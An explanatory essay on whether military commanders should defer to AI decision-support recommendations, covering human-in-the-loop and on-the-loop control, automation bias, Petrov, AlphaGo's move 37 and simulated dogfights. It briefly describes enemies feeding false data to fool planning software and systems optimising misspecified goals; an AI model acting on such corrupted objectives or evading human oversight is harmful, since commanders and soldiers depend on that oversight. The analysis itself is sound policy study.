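# Who decides when a commander doubts a machine's recommendation

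## The decision a commander faces when a machine recommends something unconventional

Armed forces now use software that recommends targets, plans and actions to commanders. Much of this advice resembles what a competent officer would have chosen anyway, but sometimes a commander must decide whether to act on a recommendation that she believes, from her training and experience, is a mistake. How a chain of command should divide authority in such cases is a question of military organisation and law, and the answer depends heavily on how people respond to advice from machines.

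Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, gives the example of a system that advises a commander to send a main battle tank into a town, where dismounted infantry (soldiers fighting on foot) would normally go. Tanks are vulnerable in towns, forests and mountains because enemy infantry can get close to them unseen, while infantry are exposed in open plains and deserts. Simpson attributes a significant share of Russia's casualties in the first year of its invasion of Ukraine to sending armoured vehicles into terrain unsuited to them. A staff officer who proposed sending the tank into the town would have to explain why.

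There might be a good reason for the recommendation. Perhaps the system's intelligence shows that enemy infantry are very unlikely to be in that part of the town. On the far side, the enemy is preparing positions that would deny the commander a crucial bridge, and a tank has the speed and firepower to break them up before they are ready. But the commander may see only the recommendation, not the probabilities behind it.

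If the commander follows the recommendation and it is wrong, she may lose the crew, the tank and the bridge. If she refuses, she can defend her choice by any accepted standard of military judgement, but she may give up a decisive advantage. Following the recommendation also shifts risk from her infantry to the tank crew, and Simpson notes that the people affected by such a shift may not know it has happened.

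### What the software does in a headquarters

A headquarters staff works out what the enemy is doing, tracks its own side's units, proposes complete options, called courses of action, to the commander, and turns her decisions into orders. A decision-support system is software that recommends a target, a plan or a course of action, which a human may accept, change or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data.

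*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work of a modern system into six functions. The software combines sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, weather and supply data into a picture that it keeps up to date. It generates information suited to each user. An officer in charge of artillery, for example, might see the likely threats, their priority and the units best able to engage them. Users can also build their own displays and workflows. The software automates some of the steps in carrying out a decision, shares its picture with other authorised users, and passes data directly to other military systems so that nobody has to retype it.

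The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. A US Army corps used it to do targeting work with 20 people that had needed 2,000 in Iraq in 2003, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. By early 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs American operations in a region or a field such as transport) had licences for it. When a human approves a target, Maven sends the target information and firing orders to the artillery units.

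Recommending that a tank go into a town is a more ambitious task than matching a known target to a gun. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the proposed uses of these systems into awareness of the situation, planning and execution, and prediction. The tank advice needs all three at once, because it depends on where the enemy is, what to do about it, and how the fight will go. Tools that attempt this are at the research stage. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (US Army Research Laboratory, 2026) describes an experimental planner, COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action and is meant to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. The Army tried it in a large exercise in California in July 2026. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat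 operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method even closer to Simpson's case, which generates and evaluates thousands of possible actions for a mechanised battalion during the fighting.

None of this makes the software an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon defines that term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), as a weapon that can choose its targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, even if no operator does anything more. A decision-support system only gives advice, which has an effect only when somebody acts on it. Wood and colleagues insist on keeping the two apart in debate, because an objection to one often doesn't apply to the other. For example, the worry that a drone can't tell a soldier from a farmer doesn't apply to a planning tool that moves friendly tanks around a map. The worry with the planning tool is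 whether the human who is supposed to decide has any real basis for deciding.

### In, on and off the loop

Discussions of military AI describe the human's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle that runs from observing a situation to acting on it. The terms for these roles are clearest when defined by who has to do something and what happens if they don't.

With a human in the loop, the machine does nothing until a human approves, so if the commander is asleep, distracted or still thinking, the tank stays where it is. With a human on the loop, the machine acts without waiting for approval, while a human watches and can stop it. If the headquarters has set its software to send movement orders automatically unless an officer objects within ten minutes, a commander who is distracted for those ten minutes sends the tank into the town. With a human off the loop, no human can approve or stop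 an individual action once the machine is active, so people must exercise any judgement beforehand.

A commander in the loop can overrule the machine by withholding her approval, even if she is unsure. A commander on the loop has to notice the problem, form a doubt strong enough to act on, and step in before the action is complete. The default action, which is what happens if no human decides in time, can therefore matter more than the quality of anyone's judgement.

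Whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on the rules a weapon's users adopt as well as on its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an Anduril drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop.

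A decision-support system's recommendation has no effect until someone accepts it, which makes these systems look like the clearest case of a human in the loop. Simpson remarks that no commander will give a machine the right to issue orders. But a system that already drafts orders and transmits them on approval would need little change to transmit them unless someone objects. The official categories help little here because they describe weapons. Just Security finds it unclear where AI that plans and proposes courses of action would fall in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems.

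### Four ways a disagreement can end

A commander who doubts the machine's advice can either follow it or reject it, and the advice can be either right or wrong. It is right if the recommended action would turn out better than the one she would otherwise choose.

| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | The tank breaks up the enemy positions and the bridge stays open. Her doubt did no harm. | Infantry go in on foot and arrive too late. She loses an advantage she could have had. |
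| **The advice is wrong** | Enemy infantry are in the town after all and destroy the tank. Her doubt was sound and she set it aside. | Infantry clear the town in the usual way. Her doubt prevented a loss. |

Researchers call the two kinds of failure automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is following machine advice that is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The table does not cover the second case, in which staff stop looking because the software raises no alarm. Probasco and colleagues describe untrained users who assume that the system knows best, even against their own judgement, and they expect the danger to be greatest where a task involves more data than a person can take in. Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is right, or preferring one's own judgement to that of a machine known to be better.

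A measure that reduces one of these failures can easily increase the other. Commanders who are told to be sceptical will follow fewer bad recommendations but reject more good ones, and telling them to trust the system has the opposite effect. A military wants its commanders to doubt the machine when it is wrong and only then, and experiments are needed to establish whether people can do this.

The two failures also leave different evidence. A destroyed tank leads to an inquiry, but when a commander turns down a good plan there is nothing to investigate, because nobody saw what it would have achieved. Simpson makes the general point that once a commander has adopted one course of action, she cannot compare the result with what would have happened under the other. Even the inquiry into the tank may mislead, because a plan with an 80 per cent chance of success fails one time in five, and investigators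 cannot tell from the wreck whether the advice was bad or the crew unlucky. An organisation that learns only from visible disasters will tend to conclude that its people trust machines too much, whether or not they do.

### Why unconventional advice is harder to check

A commander can check ordinary advice by comparing it with doctrine, with the plan her staff would have drawn up, and with what she has seen work. If the software assigns a target to a gun that cannot reach it, she can recognize the error from what she already knows.

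The tank recommendation fails this check before anyone has looked at the particulars. So does every unconventional recommendation, meaning one outside the range that competent humans in the same post would choose. Simpson shows that this follows from the definition. Had the staff judged the plan to be as safe and as promising as its rivals, it would have been within the normal human range to begin with. The knowledge that the commander would use to test the advice is exactly what the advice contradicts, so a brilliant plan and a software fault can look the same to her. (Expert commentators had this experience in 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of the game, that they took for a mistake and that later looked decisive.)

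Simpson concludes that the commander has only the system's general reliability to guide her, because she cannot assess this particular proposal on its own. That seems slightly too strong. The tank advice rests on the factual premise that few enemy infantry are in the town. If she knew that the plan depended on this and had the time, she could send a drone or a patrol to check. Her problem is partly that the premise is hidden. Simpson's conclusion does hold for other unconventional plans that may rest on hundreds of small probabilities, none of which anyone could check by observation.

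General reliability is also hard to establish in war. The commander will have trained with the system, but exercises do not include the real enemy, who adapts as the campaign goes on. Probasco and colleagues add that data on an adversary's most valuable capabilities are scarce because the adversary hides them, and that some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still can't predict the next toss. A good record may also consist mostly of ordinary recommendations, which would make it a poor guide to unconventional ones.

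Doctors in intensive care face a civilian version of the problem, and it is better documented. When they treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they must decide how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that most clinicians give about two to three litres of fluid before they turn to vasopressors. Software may recommend something different. The "AI Clinician", for example, learned from the records of 17,083 patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the system assigns a patient to one of 750 states for each four-hour period and suggests a dose of each treatment. If it recommends an early vasopressor and little fluid, the doctor is in much the same position as the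 commander with the tank.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, physicians changed their prescription in 46 per cent of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Their initial prescriptions had varied widely even though they all had the same information. Normal human choices can vary this much, so it is not always clear at what point advice becomes unconventional.

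Whether doctors should heed an AI's advice depends on the case. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, compared an AI system's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 patients had received. Overall, the AI improved on the original doctors' decisions, but its performance was significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions along with the system's imperfect advice. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time; they would have done so only 31.8 per cent of the time if they had always followed the advice. A doctor who trusted the system because of its overall record would have been most misguided in complex cases, where she most wanted help.

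The doctors in the sepsis ward faced a different decision from the commander's. Their cases were complex, but that doesn't make the software's recommendations unconventional, and nobody was trying to deceive the software. Their medical knowledge also still applied to the patient in front of them, while the commander has to ask whether her knowledge applies to this town at all.

### Four positions on who should decide

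Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, defend the commander's own judgement, meaning the ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. This ability grows with practice, and they argue that working with AI erodes it. Simpson argues that commanders have a duty to follow a system with a proven record, where the military knows that the system's recommendations serve the campaign better and at less risk to its people. Another approach is for people to set the machine's limits in advance and then supervise it within them. An essay in War on the Rocks supports only the advance decision. It places human judgement in the authorisation of force, before anyone deploys a weapon, and points out that even conventional weapons lack continuous human oversight at the tactical level. The critics in Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting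 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, doubt that people can check machine-made targets as fast as machines produce them. On that view, a human's approval is too weak a safeguard to rely on.

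## The case for letting the commander's doubt decide

A commander who dislikes a plan from her own staff can turn it down without proving that it would fail. People who defend the commander's judgement want the same rule for software. They think that if she doubts the recommendation to send a tank into the town, her doubt is reason enough to refuse it.

If the commander could refuse only by showing that the advice was wrong, she would have to refute it without seeing the probabilities behind it, perhaps within minutes. Usually she would fail, and the tank would go. The software would in effect make the decision, and she could only appeal it. A demand for proof would also discard what an experienced officer knows but can't readily put into words. She may sense that a town is too quiet, for example, before she can list what is missing.

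### What the commander knows that the software does not

The commander may know facts that nobody has entered into the system. Her superior may have told her an hour ago that the division will now cross the river elsewhere, so the bridge hardly matters. The tank crew may not have slept for two days. The system's advice doesn't account for such facts, however good its record.

She may also disagree with the judgment built into the software about what is worth risking. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat start from the view of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, that war is an act of policy and that nobody can judge its means apart from its purpose. They warn of "delegated infopolitik", meaning political and ethical choices built into a system's design, where commanders cannot see them. The tank plan contains such a choice, because it moves risk from the infantry to the crew.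 A commander who refuses the plan because she would weigh those lives differently has not made a factual mistake, so no record of accurate predictions could show that she had.

The commander's advantage in facts is less secure, since a staff officer can type the change of plan into the system. People in combat may also perceive poorly. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with an idealised soldier, who sees the world accurately and reasons well about it. The case for the veto can survive this objection, because it needs only a commander who sometimes knows something relevant that the machine doesn't. But the case is then much stronger when her doubt comes from the phone call than when she has the same map as the software and interprets it differently.

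### Owning the decision

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience that somebody has to be able to say the decision was theirs. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. The platoon's snipers reported movement and its machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and responsibility were Ramos's own.

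This story is an odd argument for human judgement, because human judgement failed in it. Every human source agreed, no machine gave advice, and Ramos had no doubt to act on. Ramos concedes that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but wants such software to inform the decision and never to make it. Ramos's main reason is that software matches patterns in pixels and cannot judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. That could stop being true as machines improve. Ramos also limits the argument to close ground combat and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

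The radio call to the commander is better evidence for the veto, because it doesn't depend on the limits of software. An officer who must follow the machine unless she can prove it wrong cannot honestly make that call. American policy also assumes that she can. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, as the Mitchell Institute (2024) quotes it, obliges people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. It is hard to see how someone could exercise care over an action she was not free to refuse. (The directive covers weapons, so it reaches a planning tool only by analogy.)

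But the commander owns the decision whether she accepts or rejects the software's output, and either choice can turn out badly. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that she may reject the output and find that her own judgement leads to unexpected casualties, or accept it and find that the computer was wrong.

### Coup d'oeil and the loss of command skill

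Clausewitz used the French term coup d'oeil, a stroke of the eye, for a commander's ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat quote him describing it as "the rapid discovery of a truth" that an ordinary mind would miss or reach only after long reflection. At the river, a commander with this ability might look at a map crowded with reports about the town and see that the fight is really about the bridge. Clausewitz thought the ability was partly inborn, but officers develop it by repeatedly making decisions on poor information.

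Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that each time a commander accepts a decision-support system's recommendation without working through the problem, she misses a chance to exercise her judgement, and accepting becomes a habit. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* describes the same loss of practice in applying doctrine, the written principles that guide how a force fights. Doctrine needs interpretation, so an officer who bases a decision on it has to reconstruct the situation for herself. If she gets a finished answer from a language model, she may approve it without ever having understood the problem. Defense.info's *Who Really Commands?* warns that mission command will wither if training exercises consistently reward officers for following the machine. Mission command is the practice of giving subordinates an aim and leaving them to choose how to achieve it, so it depends on officers who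 can think for themselves.

Direct evidence that command skill decays in this way is scarce. The closest measurements come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors find growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the software, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Spotting growths is also a visual task that doctors repeat many times a week, unlike planning a river crossing. The finding makes the worry about commanders more plausible but does not show how much skill they would lose.

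Even if the decay is real, a veto may not prevent it. A commander who is free to refuse but accepts nearly everything gets almost no practice. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat themselves cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when the advice was demonstrably wrong. If headquarters staff behave like that, the right to refuse will do little by itself. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat therefore also want academies to train officers to contest machine advice, and commanders to record their reasoning in writing. A commander who refused would have to explain her decision but would not have to prove her case.

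They also argue that if every brigade uses the same system, every brigade will tend to make the same mistakes, and an enemy who learns to fool the software in one town can fool it in the next. Commanders who think independently give the force a chance of noticing those mistakes. Officers who went through the same schools share blind spots too, but they can still provide this check if they tend to make different mistakes from the machine.

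### Petrov's decision in 1983

The most famous case of an officer disbelieving a military machine is Stanislav Petrov's, on the night of 26 September 1983. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* recounts that three weeks earlier the Soviet military had shot down an airliner that strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people, and that the country was on alert for retaliation.

Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker outside Moscow that received data from a new network of satellites built to detect American missile launches. Shortly after midnight the system reported a launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the reliability of the warning as high. Petrov's job was to report to his superiors, whose reports would reach the Soviet leadership. He had no authority to launch anything himself.

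In later interviews he said he had doubted the warning partly because he expected a real American attack to involve a huge number of missiles, and launching only five seemed a senseless way to begin a nuclear war. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. His third reason was that ground radar had found nothing, although radar could detect missiles only after they had come over the horizon. He telephoned the duty officer at military headquarters and reported a false alarm caused by a malfunction, though he put the odds of a real attack at about even. More than a quarter of an hour passed before he could be sure that no missiles were coming. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

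Petrov's doubt is the kind of doubt that defenders of the veto have in mind. It rested on his understanding of how a nuclear war would start, which the satellites could not supply, and he did not have time to prove he was right. A rule that demanded proof would have required him to report an attack.

It is harder to generalise from Petrov's success to human doubt in other cases. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night. We can't tell whether Petrov's judgement was good or merely sceptical without knowing how he would have responded to a real attack, and that was never tested. The case is also famous because it ended well. A similar judgement failed on 7 December 1941, when two American radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft. Kermit Tyler, the lieutenant on duty at the information centre, believed that they were American bombers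 due in from California and told the operators not to worry. They were Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, Tyler used information about the wider situation that the equipment did not provide, but he reached the wrong conclusion.

Petrov's refusal to believe the machine kept the peace for the moment and left time for more evidence to arrive. In the tank decision at the river, refusing also gives the enemy more time to prepare its positions. Petrov thought that his colleagues, career soldiers without his civilian education, would have passed the alarm on as real. If he was right, the outcome depended on who happened to be on shift.

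### What governments have agreed

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a written White House statement. The commitment did not cover conventional operations.

Donald Trump and Xi seem to have gone further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the evidence is a television interview. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by "SI", short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he also described the agreement as covering "major military actions". The second phrase is narrower, since sending one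 tank into a town is a military decision but hardly a major action.

According to China's written account, published by Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to keep AI always under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work.

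On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He was concerned about AI that improves itself without human direction, and he did not address military command. One of his four proposed guardrails is that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, which would be compatible with a human on the loop.

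National policies also leave open what a commander should do when she is in doubt. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, sets out the American formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the British one, "appropriate human oversight". A government could adopt either and still tell its commanders to follow the software whenever its record is good, because both concern whether a human decides.

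### Whether a free veto wastes good advice

Every unconventional recommendation invites doubt. A commander who refuses whenever she has doubts will therefore keep only the advice she could have thought of herself and lose whatever the software could have added to her skill. This is a realistic worry, because people do reject sound machine advice in experiments.

Defenders of the veto can answer that in war a strange recommendation is often a sign of bad data. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has published the argument that machine predictions get worse where data are sparse, biased or deliberately corrupted. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) warns that predictive tools can be deceived and miss rare surprises, though White's remedy is for commanders to set limits before the fighting starts. AlphaGo could see the whole board, but an enemy who wants to destroy tanks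 can make a town look empty to the software, perhaps just by keeping its infantry indoors while the drones are overhead.

This is a good reason to be suspicious of the tank plan, but the veto protects best against clumsy deception. A careful enemy would rather plant false data that lead to an ordinary-looking recommendation, which no one would think to question.

Supporters of letting the commander refuse can also point out that refusing leaves her with a plan that competent people consider sound, so a mistaken refusal should do less harm than following bad advice. This argument is persuasive when the ordinary plan is likely to work. It is much less persuasive when she is outnumbered and losing by conventional methods, which is also when she has the most to gain from an idea her staff would never have had.

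The more ambitious reply is that doubt and unfamiliarity are different things. Clausewitz admired commanders who saw what others missed, and an officer with real coup d'oeil ought to recognise a brilliant plan even when it breaks the rules. On this view, a well-trained commander can be trusted with the veto because she will refuse the tank plan for being faulty, not for being new. Perhaps some commanders can do this, but most experiments on machine advice have used simple identification tasks, which are a poor test of whether an expert can tell a brilliant plan from a faulty one. Much also depends on her experience with the software. If she has watched it make twenty strange recommendations under similar conditions, and nearly all of them worked, her unease about the next one is a weaker reason to refuse.

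## The case for following a system with a proven record

The case for following the machine rests on its record. A commander who has seen a system make twenty strange recommendations, nearly all of them sound, has some evidence that the next one is sound too, even if she cannot understand it. If the military has tested the system and found that it chooses better than commanders do, she should normally follow its recommendation even when she feels the plan is wrong.

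Simpson supports this by comparing soldiers with patients. A patient may turn down an AI system's treatment because nobody can explain it. He accepts a worse chance of recovery, but the risk is his own. When a commander turns down a better plan because she can't follow its reasoning, the risk falls on her soldiers. They accepted danger when they joined, but she owes it to them to expose them only to the danger the campaign requires. Simpson concludes that she is not free to give up a better result for a plan she can explain.

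She would still have something to decide. Simpson expects that doctors with very good diagnostic software will mainly check that it suits the case in front of them and then adopt its advice, and that commanders will do much the same. At the river, this check could cover her superior's telephone call saying that the division would cross elsewhere. The software's plan is meant to save a bridge that no longer matters, so she can refuse to send the tank without disputing the system's record. That concedes a good deal to the defenders of the veto. The two sides still disagree about the case in which she has the same facts as the software but thinks the plan is bad.

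### Unpredictable brilliance and move 37

Simpson uses the term "unpredictable brilliance" for a machine's choice that turns out to be decisive but that humans would not have made, probably even on the machine's advice. He thinks such choices are likely to be the greatest military advantage of these systems. An enemy can prepare for ordinary plans because his own staff would have drawn up something similar. The troops digging in by the bridge expect infantry, and they have probably not prepared for a plan that no officer would propose.

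One example is the second game of the March 2016 match in Seoul between AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. With move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players usually avoid this because it lets the opponent secure the territory along the edge. Fan Hui, the European champion and a judge at the match, later recalled his first reaction: "It's just bad; we don't know why". Hassabis (2026) says in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

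AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) traces the estimate to a database of 30 million moves by expert players, from which AlphaGo first learned which moves people tend to make. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced whatever led to wins. A human who tries an odd move and loses will probably drop it, and a teacher may have warned him never to try it. AlphaGo could try the move in many positions and keep it for the few where it worked. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, played 4.9 million games against itself, and beat the original program 100–0.

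AlphaGo also played to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. In Simpson's example, it would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow victory over an 89 per cent chance of a large one. People like to win by a lot, and they also use a growing lead as a sign that they are winning. That is a good rule of thumb, but it sometimes fails, and AlphaGo could take advantage of those cases.

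The same narrowness can produce a bad plan that looks equally strange. In Go, players want the program only to win. A commander wants to take the bridge, but she also wants her soldiers alive, the town standing and enough fuel for the next day. If the designers left one of these out of the goal, the software may sacrifice it for a slightly better chance of taking the bridge. The plan would then be unconventional only because it ignores something she cares about. Simpson accepts that in real life the choice of what to optimise matters a great deal.

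A move's rarity alone therefore doesn't show that it is good. Humans play rare moves too. In the fourth game Lee played move 78, which Google also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and he won the game.

### The simulated dogfights

A contest in August 2020 came closer to combat. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) describes how the Pentagon's research agency had eight companies build AI pilots for simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, from a small firm called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0, and the Center for Public Integrity reported that the human pilot never fired a shot.

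Heron's program flew head-on at its opponent, fired its gun and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots try to get behind the enemy. In training they are not allowed to attack head-on or come within 500 feet of each other, so they can't practise the shot. Scharre notes that nobody programmed the tactic; the software learned it through practice.

This result is some of the best evidence for following the machine, because it suggests that a professional rule can reflect what people can practise safely as much as what wins. An officer who rejected head-on attacks because no competent pilot makes them would have rejected the winning tactic. Verdict quoted Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who co-hosted the event, as saying that in his profession "we trust what works", although he was speaking of a limited setting.

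The setting was very limited. The program had perfect information about the position and state of both aircraft, which never happens in actual combat, according to Aviation Today (2020). The 500-foot rule also has a purpose in war, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. Heron's program won 213 times, but other companies' programs shot it down 16 times, so the tactic could fail.

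The result is also hard to apply to a headquarters because Heron's program carried out its own tactic, with reflexes no human has, while a decision-support system hands its plan to people. If the tank plan works only when the crew reaches the far side of the town within four minutes, it may be a poor plan for a crew that has always trained to move cautiously among buildings, however good it looks in the software's calculations. A record made by machines acting on their own gives a commander little evidence of how well people will carry out the advice.

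### Hill and Blair's dilemma

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) build a general argument about command from examples like move 37. Andrew Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an officer at US Army Cyber Command.

Hill and Blair argue that advanced systems will far surpass humans at some kinds of strategy, because they can find faint patterns in millions of past wargames and sensor reports and can practise against themselves without picking up human habits. The more original a plan is, they argue, the harder it will be for a commander to grasp at first, because she is used to explanations based on familiar principles and historical cases, and an original plan departs from both. Asking the system for its reasons won't solve this problem, in their view. It may give her a plausible story that has little to do with the calculation behind the plan, as a parent tells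 a child that Santa Claus brought the presents, and in combat she has no time to check.

A commander who doesn't understand a system's advice must either act on it anyway or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who follows his own system's advice. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders slowed their decisions to question the system. Hill and Blair want trust to be based on results, supported by cross-checks between independently built systems.

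The second step is the most doubtful. Hill and Blair say that creativity and comprehensibility are inversely related, but they support this only with examples, not measurements. Some original plans are easy to understand. The reason for sending the tank can be explained in two sentences, and the plan surprises the commander mainly because nobody has told her that the town is probably empty. Move 37 fits their argument better. Fan Hui could later describe how the stone connected all the others, but too late to help anyone decide whether to play it. Their argument is strongest for plans like this, whose merit lies in many small advantages that appear only as events unfold.

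The dilemma also assumes that the enemy's system gives him good advice. If that advice is often bad, a commander who refuses her own system's strangest recommendations may do better than he does.

### Sherman and Grant at Vicksburg

Hill and Blair compare machine advice to Ulysses S. Grant's plan in the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, during the American Civil War. Grant's Union army had failed for months to take Vicksburg, a fortified Confederate city on the Mississippi. He decided to cross the river below the city, leave his supply lines behind and attack from the rear. William Tecumseh Sherman, one of his corps commanders, expected disaster but did his part, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair think future commanders will see machine advice as Sherman saw Grant's plan.

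*The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant* gives the fullest account of the disagreement. Sherman asked to speak to Grant privately and told him that he was voluntarily entering a position that an enemy would be glad to spend a year manoeuvring him into. Sherman said it was an axiom of war to advance from a well-guarded base, and he wanted to go back up the river and start again from Memphis. Grant replied that the last election had gone against the war and that men had stopped volunteering in most of the North. He said a retreat to Memphis would discourage the country so much that it would supply neither men nor stores for a base. Sherman then wrote to Grant's adjutant, urging that Grant consult his generals. Grant read the letter but did not answer it. Sherman still worked as hard as if the plan had been his own. Grant recalls that when they stood on the heights behind Vicksburg in May,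 Sherman told him he had felt no positive assurance of success until that minute.

The story of Sherman and Grant shows that an excellent officer can have sound professional reasons for a doubt and still be wrong, and that an army may gain when he acts against it. It is a much weaker argument for trusting a system that cannot explain itself. Sherman knew and trusted Grant, as Hill and Blair say. He could also question Grant in private, and Grant gave him an honest reason. The reason was political, which is why the military axiom didn't settle the matter. Sherman remained unconvinced, but he knew why Grant was taking the risk. He was also under orders, whereas a commander who reads a recommendation on a screen has the authority to reject it.

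Her position is closer to that of Grant's superiors, and their part in the story supports Hill and Blair's case better than Sherman's does. On 11 May Henry Halleck, the general-in-chief, wrote ordering Grant back to the river to join another Union army before attacking Vicksburg. The letter went by way of New Orleans. Grant wrote in his memoirs that it reached him on 17 May, when his troops were already facing the enemy at the Big Black River, and that he told the officer who brought it that it came too late. If it had reached him within a day or two of being sent, a superior's caution might have stopped one of the most successful campaigns of the war. Abraham Lincoln had also thought that Grant was making a mistake, and on 13 July 1863 he wrote to Grant that "you were right and I was wrong."

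The same letter also mentions a case in which Lincoln's doubts proved right. He had never believed in the Yazoo Pass expedition, Grant's earlier attempt to reach Vicksburg through the waterways to the north. He had only "a general hope that you knew better than I", and the expedition failed. Within a few months, Lincoln had twice doubted a plan of Grant's that went ahead anyway, and Lincoln was right once. Grant's record alone would have been an ambiguous guide in May 1863, before the victory that now makes deferring to him look wise.

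### From Go to war

Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and everyone agrees who has won. AlphaGo can also practise without limit, because the games it plays against itself are real games of Go. A military planning system that practises in a simulator learns to beat the enemy its designers imagined, on ground as they modelled it, and a real battle may differ from both. If the simulator wrongly lets tanks cross a marsh, the system will eventually recommend a plan that sends them across one, and the commander will see it as just another unconventional idea.

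The difficulty remains despite later machine discoveries. Hassabis describes a "Move 37 moment" in which DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that modern AI depends on. An army can't check a plan of attack the way mathematicians can check such a method before anyone relies on it.

Machines can beat professionals even when some information is hidden, as they have in poker and the computer strategy games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Changes to the game caused more trouble. Scharre reports that OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played Dota 2, won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 online games. But whenever the game's developer added new characters or maps, the researchers had to rework the model. When an audience picked a weak set of characters for it, it stuck to its usual tactics and played badly. Newer AI systems adapt much better, so the example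 may be out of date as a measure of what machines can do. It still shows why a record can mislead, because OpenAI Five won those games on one version of Dota 2, and an enemy in wartime deliberately changes the conditions a system faces.

Simpson grants that a commander who has trained with a system will know a good deal about when to rely on it, but he says that training can only reduce the need for trust, never remove it, because exercises leave out the actual enemy. The problem continues after the first battles, because the enemy changes his methods and the plans that could unbalance him then have to be new as well. The system's record will therefore contain the least evidence about the kind of advice Simpson values most, regardless of how many tests a record needs.

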